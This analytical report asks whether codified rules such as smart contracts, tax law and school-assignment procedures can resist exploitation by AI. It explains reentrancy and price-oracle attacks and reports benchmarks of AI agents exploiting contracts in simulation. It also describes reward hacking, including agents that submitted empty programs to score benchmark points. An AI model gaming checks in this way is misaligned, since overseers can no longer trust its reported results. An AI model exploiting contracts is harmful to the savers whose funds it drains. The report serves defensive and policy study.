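# Can the rules of social, economic and legal systems be codified so that AI cannot exploit them?

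## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People can defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking it. Tax advisers do this as part of their work, and Formula One teams do it when they build a car that the rulebook doesn't forbid but its writers would never have allowed. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, an essay published by Harvard's Belfer Center in April 2021, the American computer security writer Bruce Schneier argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will do the same, at a speed and on a scale that no existing institution could handle. He treats the tax code as a kind of program that takes in a person's finances for the year and calculates the tax owed. The code contains mistakes that a clever reader can profit from. An AI might find thousands of them, while a legislature can take years to correct one.

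Schneier did not expect this to happen everywhere at once. In an interview the same year, *When AI Becomes the Hacker* (2021), he called the idea "super speculative" and said that the ease of it "depends a lot on the domain", and in particular on how people can codify the domain's rules. To codify a rule, in the sense used here, is to state it so precisely that a computer can apply it without human judgement. (Lawyers also use the word for gathering scattered law into one written code, which may be as vague as the law it replaced.)

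The remark depends on three conditions, which Schneier gives both in the essay and in a shorter piece for *Wired*, *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021). First, before an AI can start looking for exploits, someone has to put all the rules of its environment into a form that the computer can process. Second, the AI needs a goal, which programmers write as an objective function, a formula that scores each outcome. Third, it needs feedback on how well it is doing, or it cannot improve. Chess meets all three conditions, and nothing outside the board affects the result. Tax and finance come close because many of their rules are already formulas, and Schneier guessed that AI would find its first exploits in finance. He used sport as an example of the opposite. Somebody discovered that a curved hockey stick gives faster and more accurate shots, and the rules had not addressed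 curved sticks because nobody had thought of them. To discover this, an AI would need to understand the players' bodies and the aerodynamics of the puck as well as the rulebook. Most human systems are ambiguous in this way, and Schneier thought the ambiguity would protect them for a while.

The Belfer Center essay also contains a claim that seems to conflict with this one: flexible social norms are easier to exploit than rigid rules, because they leave more room for interpretation and so have more loopholes. The two claims are compatible, but only if we distinguish the number of loopholes in a system from how hard they are for a machine to find. An ambiguous system may have many loopholes that no machine in 2021 could search for. If machines learn to search for them, ambiguity will no longer protect the system.

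Schneier also argues that no system of rules can be free of loopholes, citing the mathematician Kurt Gödel in support. I would not put much weight on that.

 

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and simple enough for a computer to list, leaves some arithmetical statements that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms. A loophole is a different kind of defect, because a rulebook can give a definite answer in every case and still give the wrong one in some.

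### Something to search, something to check

Codification can help both attackers and defenders. For attackers, it meets Schneier's first condition, because once the rules are code, a program can try millions of variations on a transaction and keep the profitable ones. It also gives defenders an exact text to test. An engineer can write a formal specification, which states exactly, in logic or code, what the rules must do or must never allow, and then look for any case where the rules violate it.

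*Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro, 2026) describes a course on security, law and logic that the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro taught at Yale with the computer scientist Ruzica Piskac. Piskac lectured on theorem provers and model checkers, programs that use mathematical logic to verify that software is safe. Microsoft used a model checker to catch bugs in device drivers, the software that connects Windows to printers and graphics cards, before the drivers shipped. Shapiro's article is about applying programs of this kind, which apply rules exactly as written, to the law. They can find loopholes before lawyers do, which may be good or bad depending on who runs them and when.

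Schneier wants legislators, watchdogs and newspapers to run the checker on a bill before it passes. Anyone could feed in the draft and publish the flaws while there was still time to argue about them. He expects defenders to win in the long run, after a dangerous transition in which attackers search for flaws in all the laws that nobody has checked this way. He concedes that publishing a flaw does not fix it. Some flaws are there because a lobbyist asked for them, and finding them will not make the bill's sponsor remove them.

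The defender also has a harder job than the attacker in one respect, because a checker needs a statement of what the rules or code must do. For a device driver, "must not crash the computer" covers much of what is needed. For a tax relief, somebody has to write down exactly what the relief is for, and the people who voted for it may not agree.

### Exploit, loophole and breach

Suppose a supermarket limits each stay in its car park to two hours so that spaces keep coming free for shoppers. An office worker who parks there from nine to five commits a breach, which is conduct that breaks the wording of a rule. A colleague drives out every two hours and comes straight back in. No single stay is too long, but the car takes up a space all day. This is an exploit, which is conduct that satisfies the wording or code of a rule while defeating its purpose. The loophole is the gap that the exploit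 uses, in this case the absence of any limit on returning. The manager can close it with a patch, which is an amendment aimed at one particular loophole, such as "no return within two hours".

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Cameras and fines deal with the first driver but achieve nothing against the second, because the camera will record a car that is following the rules.

Schneier uses the term "hack", which he applies only to conduct that the designers neither intended nor anticipated. In this report, an exploit does not have to be unexpected, because legislatures often know about a loophole for years.

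One act can also exploit one rule and break another. Schneier's favourite example is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to recognise an official emissions test and switch on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The software exploited the test by satisfying its procedure while defeating its purpose, and it was also illegal.

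An official interpretation of the existing text can close some loopholes without a patch. A 2017 American tax law capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018 onward, and some taxpayers tried to avoid the cap by paying their 2018 bills in 2017. Days before the year ended, the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, announced when this would work. According to Schneier, it mostly would not. Congress had not amended the law. This remedy exists only where somebody has the authority to say what a text means.

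### Rules, standards and vehicles in the park

A rule fixes the answer in advance, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as "drive carefully", leaves the answer to later judgement. A computer with a radar reading can apply the speed limit. It can apply the standard only if somebody first replaces it with rules, or lets the machine do the judging. (The choice between them has an economics as well, since rules tend to cost more to write and standards more to apply.)

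"Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961) by the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, explains why lawmakers need both rules and standards. Hart's example of a standard is the duty of due care in the law of negligence. One could try to turn it into a rule that drivers must stop, look and listen. But sometimes stopping and looking would not avert the danger, and sometimes the driver is taking a dying man to hospital. Rules work well where one fact nearly always outweighs the other circumstances. Hart's simplest example is killing, which lawmakers can prohibit with a short list of exceptions, such as self-defence. Rules also work where people mainly need a clear answer and it hardly matters which, as with the side of the road to drive on. Hart concluded that human lawmakers' inability to foresee cases varies from one field of conduct to another. Schneier made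 the same point about AI sixty years later with his phrase "depends on the domain".

Even a rule consists of words, though, and Hart (1958) argued in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. His best-known example is a law that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The law plainly covers a car, but its application to a bicycle, roller skates, a toy automobile or an aeroplane is debatable. In his later book he called this feature open texture, meaning that the application of ordinary words to unforeseen cases is not settled in advance.

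The term "open texture" almost certainly came from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann (Zeifert 2020, *Rethinking Hart*). Waismann asked what we should say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. A word that seems perfectly precise today can become doubtful when such a thing turns up, so he regarded open texture as the possibility of vagueness rather than vagueness itself. He contrasted it with the closed texture of mathematical concepts. Codification tries to give legal words that closed texture.

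Hart argued that a longer definition of "vehicle" would not solve the problem, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances and so have not decided what they want in each. Those who passed the ban chose peace and quiet over cars and buses, but they never chose between peace and quiet and a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. A more skilled drafter could not write down their decision on toy cars, because they never made one. Lawmakers could settle everything beforehand if the world had a finite number of features and they knew them all, which is true of chess but not of a park. Hart called that a world fit for "mechanical" jurisprudence.

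Codification is still possible. A council can always declare that anything with wheels and a motor is a vehicle. But in Hart's account, it then decides "in the dark" cases that nobody has thought about, and will sometimes have to ban things it would have wanted to allow.

Hart's critic Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asked whether the ban on vehicles would apply to a working Second World War truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the ban should keep it out. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller challenged the core, the idea that a rule's words can ever decide a case without some understanding of what the rule is for, and had little quarrel with the penumbra.

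Fuller's second example is closer to an exploit. A statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who has fallen asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Under the statute's wording, only the passenger has committed an offence, although its purpose is to stop people like the second man. If the second man had deliberately stayed awake until dawn to avoid breaking the rule, he would have been exploiting it.

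A more precise statute could define sleep by a pattern of brain waves that every officer could measure with a meter. This would remove all doubt about who is asleep, but the results would be as bad as before, because the tired passenger would certainly be guilty and the camper certainly innocent. Precision removes the uncertainty that Hart described but not the gap between wording and purpose that Fuller described, and exploits depend on that gap. A judge may be able to close it by reading the statute in the light of its aim, but a computer that applies only the codified text cannot, unless someone has codified the aim too.

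### Reward hacking, and what has changed since 2021

AI researchers encounter the same gap. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself so that better-rewarded actions become more likely. Reward hacking occurs when an AI scores well on its training measure without doing what its designers intended. In 2018 a programmer who wanted a robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back.

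The vacuum cleaner found its loophole by trial and error, without being told to look for one or understanding that it was using one. Schneier therefore distinguishes an AI instructed to search the tax code for loopholes from one that finds an exploit by accident while pursuing an ordinary goal. He worries more about the second because its owners may never notice the exploit. *AIs as Modern Genies* compares this problem to that of King Midas, who could not list in advance all the restrictions needed on his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Hart's park-keepers likewise could not list in advance every case, such as toy cars, that their rule would have to address.

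Schneier's first condition, that someone must formalise the rules, dates from before language models could read statutes as text. A language model is a program that has learned from enormous quantities of writing to predict what comes next in a text, so it can read and produce ordinary prose. In 2021 Schneier thought such systems did little more than repeat their sources, and he predicted that tax lawyers would remain fully employed for the foreseeable future. His view has since changed considerably. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) predicts that models which find hundreds of flaws in complex software will be equally effective at finding new tax loopholes. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) recalls that he once called AI hacking mostly science fiction and reports seeing it more and more, especially in the past year.

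The other two conditions still apply. Anyone can type a goal into a language model, but feedback is harder to get. A chess program gets its result as soon as the game ends, whereas the inventor of a tax scheme may wait years for a court to rule on it.

Ambiguity might protect a system in two ways. It might stop a machine from searching the rules at all. Schneier had this protection in mind in 2021, and it is the one language models threaten most directly. Ambiguity might also let a judge disallow an exploit after someone has found it. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes researchers who used language models to look for flaws in German law and who say that courts block most exploits through interpretation. They doubt that this will be enough once exploits become easy to find.

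This report examines eight cases, ordered roughly from the most codified domain to the least. Smart contracts, programs that hold and pay out money, come first because their code is the rule. The second case is the procedures for allotting school places and counting votes, which are short enough for mathematicians to prove what a participant can gain by misreporting a preference. The third is the benefits and tax calculations that programmers have translated from statute into code, and the fourth is tax law at large, where courts look beyond the text. The fifth and sixth are the law against price-fixing and the law of the road, which took shape before pricing software and driverless cars existed. The seventh is SocioHack, an experiment in which researchers trained a language model inside 72 simulated rule systems and could observe the search for exploits under controlled conditions. The eighth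 is whole legal systems, written in ordinary language, in which researchers have searched for unrecorded flaws.

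## Smart contracts, where the rules are program code

A blockchain is a ledger stored as identical copies on thousands of computers. People send transactions, and the computers group these into blocks. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry leaves a mismatch that the other computers can detect. No bank or company owns the ledger. The computers follow a shared procedure to agree on which block comes next.

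Bitcoin uses its ledger mainly to record payments. Ethereum, which started in 2015 and has its own currency, ether, also stores programs called smart contracts on its ledger. A smart contract can hold money and pay it out when someone sends it a message that meets the conditions in its code. It need not be a contract in the legal sense. Many smart contracts work as exchanges or lenders, and this business is called decentralised finance, or DeFi.

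Smart contracts are more fully codified than any other part of the economy. A statute needs an official or a judge to apply it, but a smart contract carries out its own rules. Every computer on the network runs the same code on the same inputs and gets the same result. Most of the facts that the code needs, such as who owns how many tokens, are entries in the ledger, so nobody has to interpret them as a court might have to decide whether a bicycle is a vehicle. The rules are also hard to break, because a transaction that the code forbids fails. A thief can still steal a password, but someone who empties a contract by calling its own functions has complied with every rule in it, so the theft is an exploit rather than a breach.

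Smart contracts also meet all three of Schneier's conditions. The rules are in a form that a computer can process, and the goal is a number, the attacker's balance. Feedback takes seconds, because anyone can copy the current state of the ledger onto their own machine and test an attack there. Defenders have fewer options. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) points out that deployed contracts are unchangeable by design and that their owners may be pseudonymous, so a researcher who finds a flaw may have nobody to report it to.

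### The attack on The DAO

The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, was an investment fund without managers. Investors sent ether to a smart contract and received tokens that let them vote on which projects the fund would finance. In the spring of 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million. This was roughly a seventh of all ether in existence.

The designers wanted dissenters to be able to leave, so they wrote a function that moved a departing member's share into a new, separate fund. It worked in this order:

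1. Look up how many tokens the member holds and calculate their share of the ether.
2. Move that share to the new fund.
3. Pay the member any reward they have earned so far.
4. Set the member's token balance to zero.

The loophole was in the order of the last two steps. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can itself be a smart contract, and receiving the payment can run its code. The attacker collected the reward through a contract whose code called the leaving function again. The function started again at step 1, where the old balance was still on record, and moved the same share a second time. By running the function 20 times this way, a member entitled to 100 ether would leave with 2,000. Programmers call this reentrancy and can prevent it by setting the balance to zero before paying anything out. Five days before the attack, one of the people behind the project had assured investors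 that a recently discovered bug of this type put none of their money at risk.

On 17 June 2016 the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth between $50 million and $60 million, which was close to a third of the fund.

It was not obvious that this was theft, because The DAO's website had told investors that the code on the blockchain set the terms and overrode any description in plain English. The day after the attack, someone claiming to be the attacker published an open letter, though nobody has confirmed the claim. The writer described the extra ether as a feature that the code offered to members who left, and threatened to sue anyone who took it back.

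The code also left time to respond, because nobody could withdraw money from a new fund for about four weeks. Volunteers used the same loophole to move most of the remaining ether to safety. On 20 July, most of the network switched to a new version of the Ethereum software, with a one-off exception that moved the ether out of The DAO and its offshoots and into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. The old transactions stayed on record. No existing rule of Ethereum authorised the new transfer, which took effect because enough of the people running the computers thought it should. A minority refused to switch, and their version of the ledger survives as Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the money.

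So even in the most codified domain, people stopped the first major exploit by deciding that the code allowed something it was not meant to allow. They do not make such exceptions routinely. In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled a shared program and froze about 500,000 ether in other people's wallets. The owners asked for a similar exception and never got one.

### What a proof guarantees

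Formal verification could have caught The DAO's flaw before anyone invested. It means proving mathematically that a program meets its formal specification in every case the model covers. Ordinary testing tries only some inputs, so it can miss cases that nobody thought to try. The DAO's specification might have said that no member can ever take out more than their share. Any attempt to prove this would have failed at step 3, as long as the model allowed the recipient of a payment to call back into the fund's code.

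A toy lending contract shows both the power of the method and its limit. Suppose savers have deposited $1 million in digital dollars. Anyone may borrow from this pool by leaving tokens (call them acorns) as security, up to half of what the acorns are worth. The contract learns the price of an acorn from a price feed, which reports the latest price on some exchange. Write L for a borrower's loan in dollars, C for the number of acorns they have left as security and p for the price that the feed reports. The property to prove is that whenever the borrowing function finishes,

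L ≤ ½ × p × C.

The function contains a line that calculates this limit and cancels the transaction if the new loan would exceed it. A proving program treats L, p and C as unknowns and tries to show that, for all their possible values, no path through the code finishes with the limit exceeded. If it succeeds, a borrower cannot get a loan above the limit by choosing particular amounts or by calling back into the contract, as in the attack on The DAO. The proof covers only the model of the network, so this guarantee may fail if the real network behaves differently.

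Now suppose the feed takes its price from a small automated exchange holding 100,000 acorns and $100,000. Many such exchanges require the number of dollars multiplied by the number of tokens to stay the same after every trade, and set the price of a token at the dollars divided by the tokens. In this exchange, the product is 10 billion and the price is $1.

A borrower pays $400,000 into the exchange. The exchange now holds $500,000, so it must keep 20,000 acorns to preserve the product, and it hands over the other 80,000. The price is now $500,000 divided by 20,000, or $25. The borrower takes the 80,000 acorns to the lender, which values them at $2 million and lends half of that, the savers' entire $1 million.

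The property still holds, because $1 million is exactly half of 80,000 times $25. But the borrower has no reason to repay. They have spent $400,000 and received $1 million, and the lender is left with acorns that will sell for about $80,000 once the price returns to $1. (The remaining $320,000 of the savers' loss goes to other traders, who buy acorns elsewhere for $1 and sell them to the exchange until its price comes back down.)

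The borrower doesn't need $400,000 of their own. Park and Gleason, in *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, describe how attackers raise the money with a flash loan, which they take out and repay within a single transaction. If they fail to repay it, the network reverses the whole transaction, including the loan, so the flash lender risks very little.

The proof is correct for every value of p, including a false one. The savers wanted security that would fetch at least twice the loan in a forced sale. The programmer wrote "the price on this exchange" instead, because a contract can read a recorded price but cannot determine what the security is really worth. The railway statute that defined sleep by brain waves had the same defect.

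A better specification would model the exchange as well as the lender. The prover could then check whether anybody can profit at the savers' expense within one transaction, and it would find the trade above. The lender might then patch the contract to use the average price over the past hour. That would stop an attack funded by a flash loan, which lasts only one transaction, but not an attack by someone with enough money to hold the price up for an hour.

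*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 541 attacks from 2020 to 2026 by the underlying fault in the code. Errors in a contract's own arithmetic or bookkeeping account for 32%, price manipulation for 23%, missing permission checks for 18%, unchecked inputs for 17% and reentrancy for 9%. Apart from price manipulation, most of these faults violate a property that a programmer could have specified without referring to anything outside the ledger. This suggests that proofs could in principle have prevented up to three-quarters of the attacks. The figure would be lower in practice, because someone would have had to think of the right property for each contract beforehand.

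### AI agents on real contracts

Smart contracts make it unusually easy to measure how well AI can exploit a codified system. Researchers copy the ledger as it stood just before a real attack and give an AI agent access to the copy. An agent is a language model that can run programs and act on the results over many steps. The researchers then count the money the agent takes from the copy, so no real money is at stake.

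In a project for Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested whether AI models could exploit smart contracts. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, published in December 2025, contains 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited since 2020. Ten models, each given eight attempts per contract, together exploited 207 of them. Since people write up such attacks on the web, accounts of many of these attacks may have been in the models' training data. The researchers therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. The three strongest models together exploited 19 of these, taking $4.6 million in simulation, 92% of it from just two contracts.

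They then ran two of the models on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws. In one contract, the developers had left out the keyword that marks a function as read-only. The function was supposed to estimate a holder's rewards, but every call to it credited the caller with extra tokens. The exploits on the two contracts were worth $3,694 together, and running the cheaper model on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. After costs, an attacker would have earned an average of $109 per exploit.

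That is a poor return for an attacker, who has to pay for thousands of fruitless scans to find one contract worth attacking, but a developer can scan their own contract for about a dollar before deploying it. After deployment, it may be too late to fix a flaw. The researchers got no answer from the developers of the first contract and found no way to contact those of the second. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, someone independently used it to take about $1,000.

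More tests followed in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark of 117 flaws from 40 security audits. The company's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting flaws, against 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Agents did worse at defence. The best agents found 45.6% of the flaws and fixed 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, which reports a slightly earlier version of the figures. OpenAI suggests that the attacker's goal is clearer, an explanation that fits Schneier's condition about feedback. An agent trying to drain a contract can carry on until the money is gone, while an agent auditing one sometimes stops after finding a single flaw.

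Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, doubted that such scores would carry over to real attacks, because most of the audits were old enough for the models to have seen them. They collected 22 attacks that took place after every model they tested had been released. The best agent found 65% of the flaws, but five agents produced no profitable exploits in 110 attempts.

In April, Park and Gleason, who work for the crypto investor a16z, got a similar result when they tested GPT-5.4 on 20 real cases of price manipulation, the fault in the toy lender. It exploited two without guidance and 14 with written guidance drawn from the same 20 attacks. In the failed cases it still identified the flaw, but it could not put together the sequence of trades, or it wrongly concluded that the attack would be unprofitable.

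A month later, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported on an updated SCONE-bench with 12 attacks from 2026. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release, exploited all 12. In June, Huang and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and software on 200 of their cases, and told the agents which function was faulty and what type of fault it had.

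| Test | Targets | Success | Simulated takings | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, all past attacks | 405 contracts | 51% (ten models combined) | $550.1 million | – |
| The same, attacks after training | 34 contracts | 56% (three models combined) | $4.6 million | – |
| The same, no known flaw | 2,849 contracts | 2 new flaws | $3,694 | $1.22 |
| OpenAI | Part of a set of 117 flaws | 71.0% | – | – |
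| Peng and colleagues | 22 attacks | 0 of 110 attempts | $0 | – |
| Park and Gleason | 20 price manipulations | 10%, or 70% with guidance | – | – |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 attacks | 100% | $35 million | – |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 attacks | 43.7% of the real attackers' profit, on average | $57.4 million | $2.39 |

The zero and the 100% are only two months apart. Better models cannot explain the whole difference, because older models also exploited some of the 12 contracts that Mythos Preview did. The test conditions probably mattered just as much. In the original SCONE-bench, each agent received the contract's source code and a million units of play currency, and the headline figures count the best of eight attempts. The agents that Peng and colleagues tested had to look up the state of the ledger and raise the tokens for the attack themselves, and many got stuck there. Real attackers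 face the harder conditions, but they can also try as often as they like. I would therefore treat the zero as a result for early 2026 models working alone, not as a limit on what AI can do here. Cheng and colleagues found that simulated takings had recently been doubling every 0.7 months across successive Anthropic models.

Patching is harder, partly because most contracts do not allow it. Only 153 of the 541 contracts that Huang and colleagues collected used a proxy, a fixed address that forwards calls to a program the owner can replace. (Customers must then trust whoever can replace the program.) On a subset of these, Huang and colleagues asked agents to write a patch that would stop the original attack and still allow past legitimate transactions. GPT-5.5, the best at exploiting contracts, succeeded in 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of its patches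 also allowed the legitimate transactions, because it mostly stopped attacks by disabling the function they exploited. Lawmakers face the same problem, since it is easy to stop an exploit by banning everything that resembles it.

But the evidence on patching is mixed. Peng and colleagues cite an EVMbench experiment in which GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of flaws after testers told it which mechanism was broken. Huang and colleagues' test may be stricter because it replays what real customers did, which can include uses of the contract that no test-writer would think of.

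Some agents also exploited the scoring rules of *CyberChainBench* itself. An early version gave agents 0.3 points for submitting an attack program that compiled, meaning that the computer accepted it as valid code. Some agents collected the points by submitting empty programs, which is a form of reward hacking. The researchers fixed this by rewarding only money actually taken.

### "The code allowed it" in court

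In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, Schneier called smart contracts "a dumb idea" because they remove the human process that he regards as a security feature. Victims can still turn to a human process by going to court, but the case of Avraham Eisenberg shows the limits of that option.

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform that ran on smart contracts. In October 2022 Eisenberg did to it roughly what the borrower did to the toy lender. He used two accounts to take both sides of a large bet on the price of MNGO, Mango's own token, then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied Mango's price feed. The price rose more than tenfold, and one account showed an enormous paper profit. He used it as security to borrow about $110 million in other currencies, which he did not intend to repay. A few days later he publicly defended the trades as "legal open market actions, using the protocol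 as designed". He returned about $67 million under a deal with Mango's token holders, who agreed not to pursue criminal charges. The deal did not bind prosecutors, and in April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025), he acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud and vacated the two commodities convictions, which left prosecutors free to consider a new trial on those charges.

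The commodities convictions failed because prosecutors brought the case in the wrong district, so the outcome did not depend on whether the code allowed the trades. American prosecutors must bring a case in a district where an essential part of the crime took place, and Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) sets out the links to New York that the government relied on. A contractor for one of the exchanges had staff in Manhattan who helped to identify the manipulation, and a Mango investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw tokens. The judge held that neither was an essential part of the offence.

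The wire fraud charge had the same problem with geography, but it also failed on substance, and here the code did matter. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, roughly a false statement that would influence the victim's decision. TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* reports that Mango had no terms of service, did not prohibit manipulation and did not require borrowers to repay their loans. The judge found that the evidence did not show Eisenberg telling Mango anything false. A bank would have asked him what the security was worth and whether he meant to repay, and a lie in reply could have been fraud. Mango's code checked only whether the numbers met its conditions, which they did.

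The ruling gives only limited support to the defence that "the code allowed it". WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) interprets the ruling to mean that a platform's code can define what its users may expect of each other on that platform. But the judge assessed Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, and Mango's code was no defence for those purchases. On this reading, a trader can still be guilty of manipulating a market to feed a false price to a contract, even if the contract accepts that price.

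Prosecutors appealed the wire fraud acquittal in 2026. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes their argument that the decision "would unsettle traditional understandings of fraud" and their complaint that the judge had ignored critical evidence. Judges in tax cases can consider a transaction's substance rather than its form, but a fraud conviction requires deception, which is difficult to establish when a program doesn't require its users to state anything. A platform can make the prosecutor's job easier by publishing terms in ordinary language that forbid manipulation and require borrowers to repay, because its users would then have made a promise that the code alone doesn't require.

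## School places and elections, where resistance to gaming can be proved or ruled out

A procedure that allots school places or elects a chair relies on what people say they want, whereas a smart contract works mainly from entries in its own ledger. No official can check whether people's stated preferences are sincere, and a family that ranks schools in a false order breaks no rule. The only protection is a procedure in which a false ranking gains the family nothing, which economists call strategy-proof.

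Let f be the procedure that turns everyone's rankings into an outcome, t one participant's true ranking, q any other ranking they might submit, and R the rankings that everyone else submits. The procedure is strategy-proof if, for every participant and every t, q and R, the participant likes f(t, R) at least as much as f(q, R). Honesty must be a best choice whatever the others submit, even if they lie, so nobody needs to guess what the others will do.

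Mathematicians can often prove either that a procedure is strategy-proof for every possible set of rankings or that no procedure of a certain kind can be. The first kind of proof is like formal verification, which covers every input to a program.

### A worked example from Boston

In 1999 Boston adopted a procedure for its public schools that several other American cities also used. Families ranked up to five schools. The city put the applicants to each school in order of priority, depending on whether they had a brother or sister there, whether they lived within walking distance and, after that, on a lottery number. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, describe how it worked:

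1. Look only at first choices. Each school gives its places to the pupils who ranked it first, in order of priority, until the places or the pupils run out. These places are final.
2. Look at the second choices of pupils who still have no place, and fill the remaining places in the same way.
3. Carry on down the lists.

Suppose three pupils are applying to three schools with one place each. A pupil who lives near a school has priority there, and otherwise the place goes to the pupil with the lowest lottery number.

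| Pupil | True ranking | Lives near | Lottery number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Birch | 3 |
| Noah | Birch, Ash, Cedar | Ash | 1 |
| Olivia | Ash, Birch, Cedar | none of them | 2 |

If every family is honest, Maya and Olivia both apply to Ash in the first round. Neither lives near it, so the lottery decides, and Olivia gets the place. Noah is the only applicant to Birch and gets in. In the second round Maya tries Birch, which is now full, and ends up at Cedar, her last choice.

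Now suppose Maya's parents put Birch first. She beats Noah there because she lives nearby, and so gets her second choice instead of her third. Noah, whose family was honest, goes to Cedar.

Deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, makes no place final until the end. Each school holds its places for the best applicants so far, and drops one of them if somebody with higher priority applies later. With honest lists it runs like this:

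1. Maya and Olivia apply to Ash, and Noah applies to Birch. Ash holds its place for Olivia and rejects Maya.
2. Maya applies to Birch. She lives nearby, so Birch drops Noah for her.
3. Noah applies to Ash. He lives nearby, so Ash drops Olivia for him.
4. Olivia applies to Birch, which rejects her, and then to Cedar, which has room.

| Procedure | Maya | Noah | Olivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, all honest | Cedar (3rd choice) | Birch (1st) | Ash (1st) |
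| Boston, Maya lies | Birch (2nd) | Cedar (3rd) | Ash (1st) |
| Deferred acceptance, all honest | Birch (2nd) | Ash (2nd) | Cedar (3rd) |
| Deferred acceptance, Maya lies | Birch (2nd) | Ash (2nd) | Cedar (3rd) |

Lying no longer helps Maya, and it could have left her with a school she liked less. If Olivia's family had moved away before the deadline, Maya would have got into Ash by ranking the schools honestly, but she would have stayed at Birch if she had put it first.

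This holds in general because being rejected by one school doesn't hurt a pupil's chances at the next under deferred acceptance. In the Boston procedure, Birch permanently filled its places while Maya was applying to Ash, whereas under deferred acceptance she can apply to Birch a round later and still be considered on her priority. Wherever she ends up, every school higher on her list rejected her because it had filled its places with pupils who had higher priority there. Her priority depends on her address, her siblings and the lottery, so changing her list can't improve it. The full proof, published by the economist Alvin Roth in 1982, also rules out an indirect gain from lying, in which her false list changes where other pupils apply and so frees a place at a school she prefers.

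### Why Boston changed, and what it gave up

Boston's school officials invited Roth and three other economists to a meeting in October 2003, after a newspaper article about the procedure's weaknesses. The officials wanted evidence that families were gaming the procedure.

Some of the evidence was in writing. A volunteer group of parents in the west of the city advised its members either to put a less popular school first or to gamble on a popular one and choose a "safe" second. Members swapped estimates by email of how many siblings would take up places at a given school that year. The city's own guide recommended less popular schools to families wanting a better chance of their "first choice" (the guide's quotation marks).

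The lists were harder to interpret, because nobody knew what the families wanted. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues therefore looked for a choice that would be a mistake whatever a family's preferences. If more pupils rank a school first than it has places, it fills up in the first round, so ranking it second is a waste. At the Lyndon, a popular primary school with 50 places, 151 families ranked it first and only 45 ranked it second, which suggests that many parents knew this. But of 15,135 pupils in the 2001–02 data, 2,910 (19%) ranked two such schools first and second, and 782 of those got no place at any school they had listed. At least 63 of the 782 would have got one if they had left out the second school.

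Sixty-three is a small number, but it is a lower bound because it includes only one kind of mistake and one way of correcting it. It also leaves out pupils such as Noah, who lose a place because somebody else played the system well. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, told the School Committee that a strategy-proof procedure "levels the playing field" for parents who do not strategise or who strategise badly. In July 2005 the committee voted for deferred acceptance.

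About 80% of families got the school they ranked first under the old procedure, which made it look successful, but many had put first a school they thought they could get rather than the one they most wanted. When the economists ran deferred acceptance on the old lists for primary schools, the share who got their stated first choice fell from 77.9% to 73.7%. That drop is weak evidence of how many families got the school they wanted.

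The change had a drawback. In the example, deferred acceptance puts Maya at Birch and Noah at Ash, though each would prefer the other's place. They could swap without affecting Olivia's place at Cedar, but Maya would then be at Ash, which Olivia wanted and had a better claim to than Maya. Deferred acceptance never allows this, and economists call an assignment without such grievances stable.

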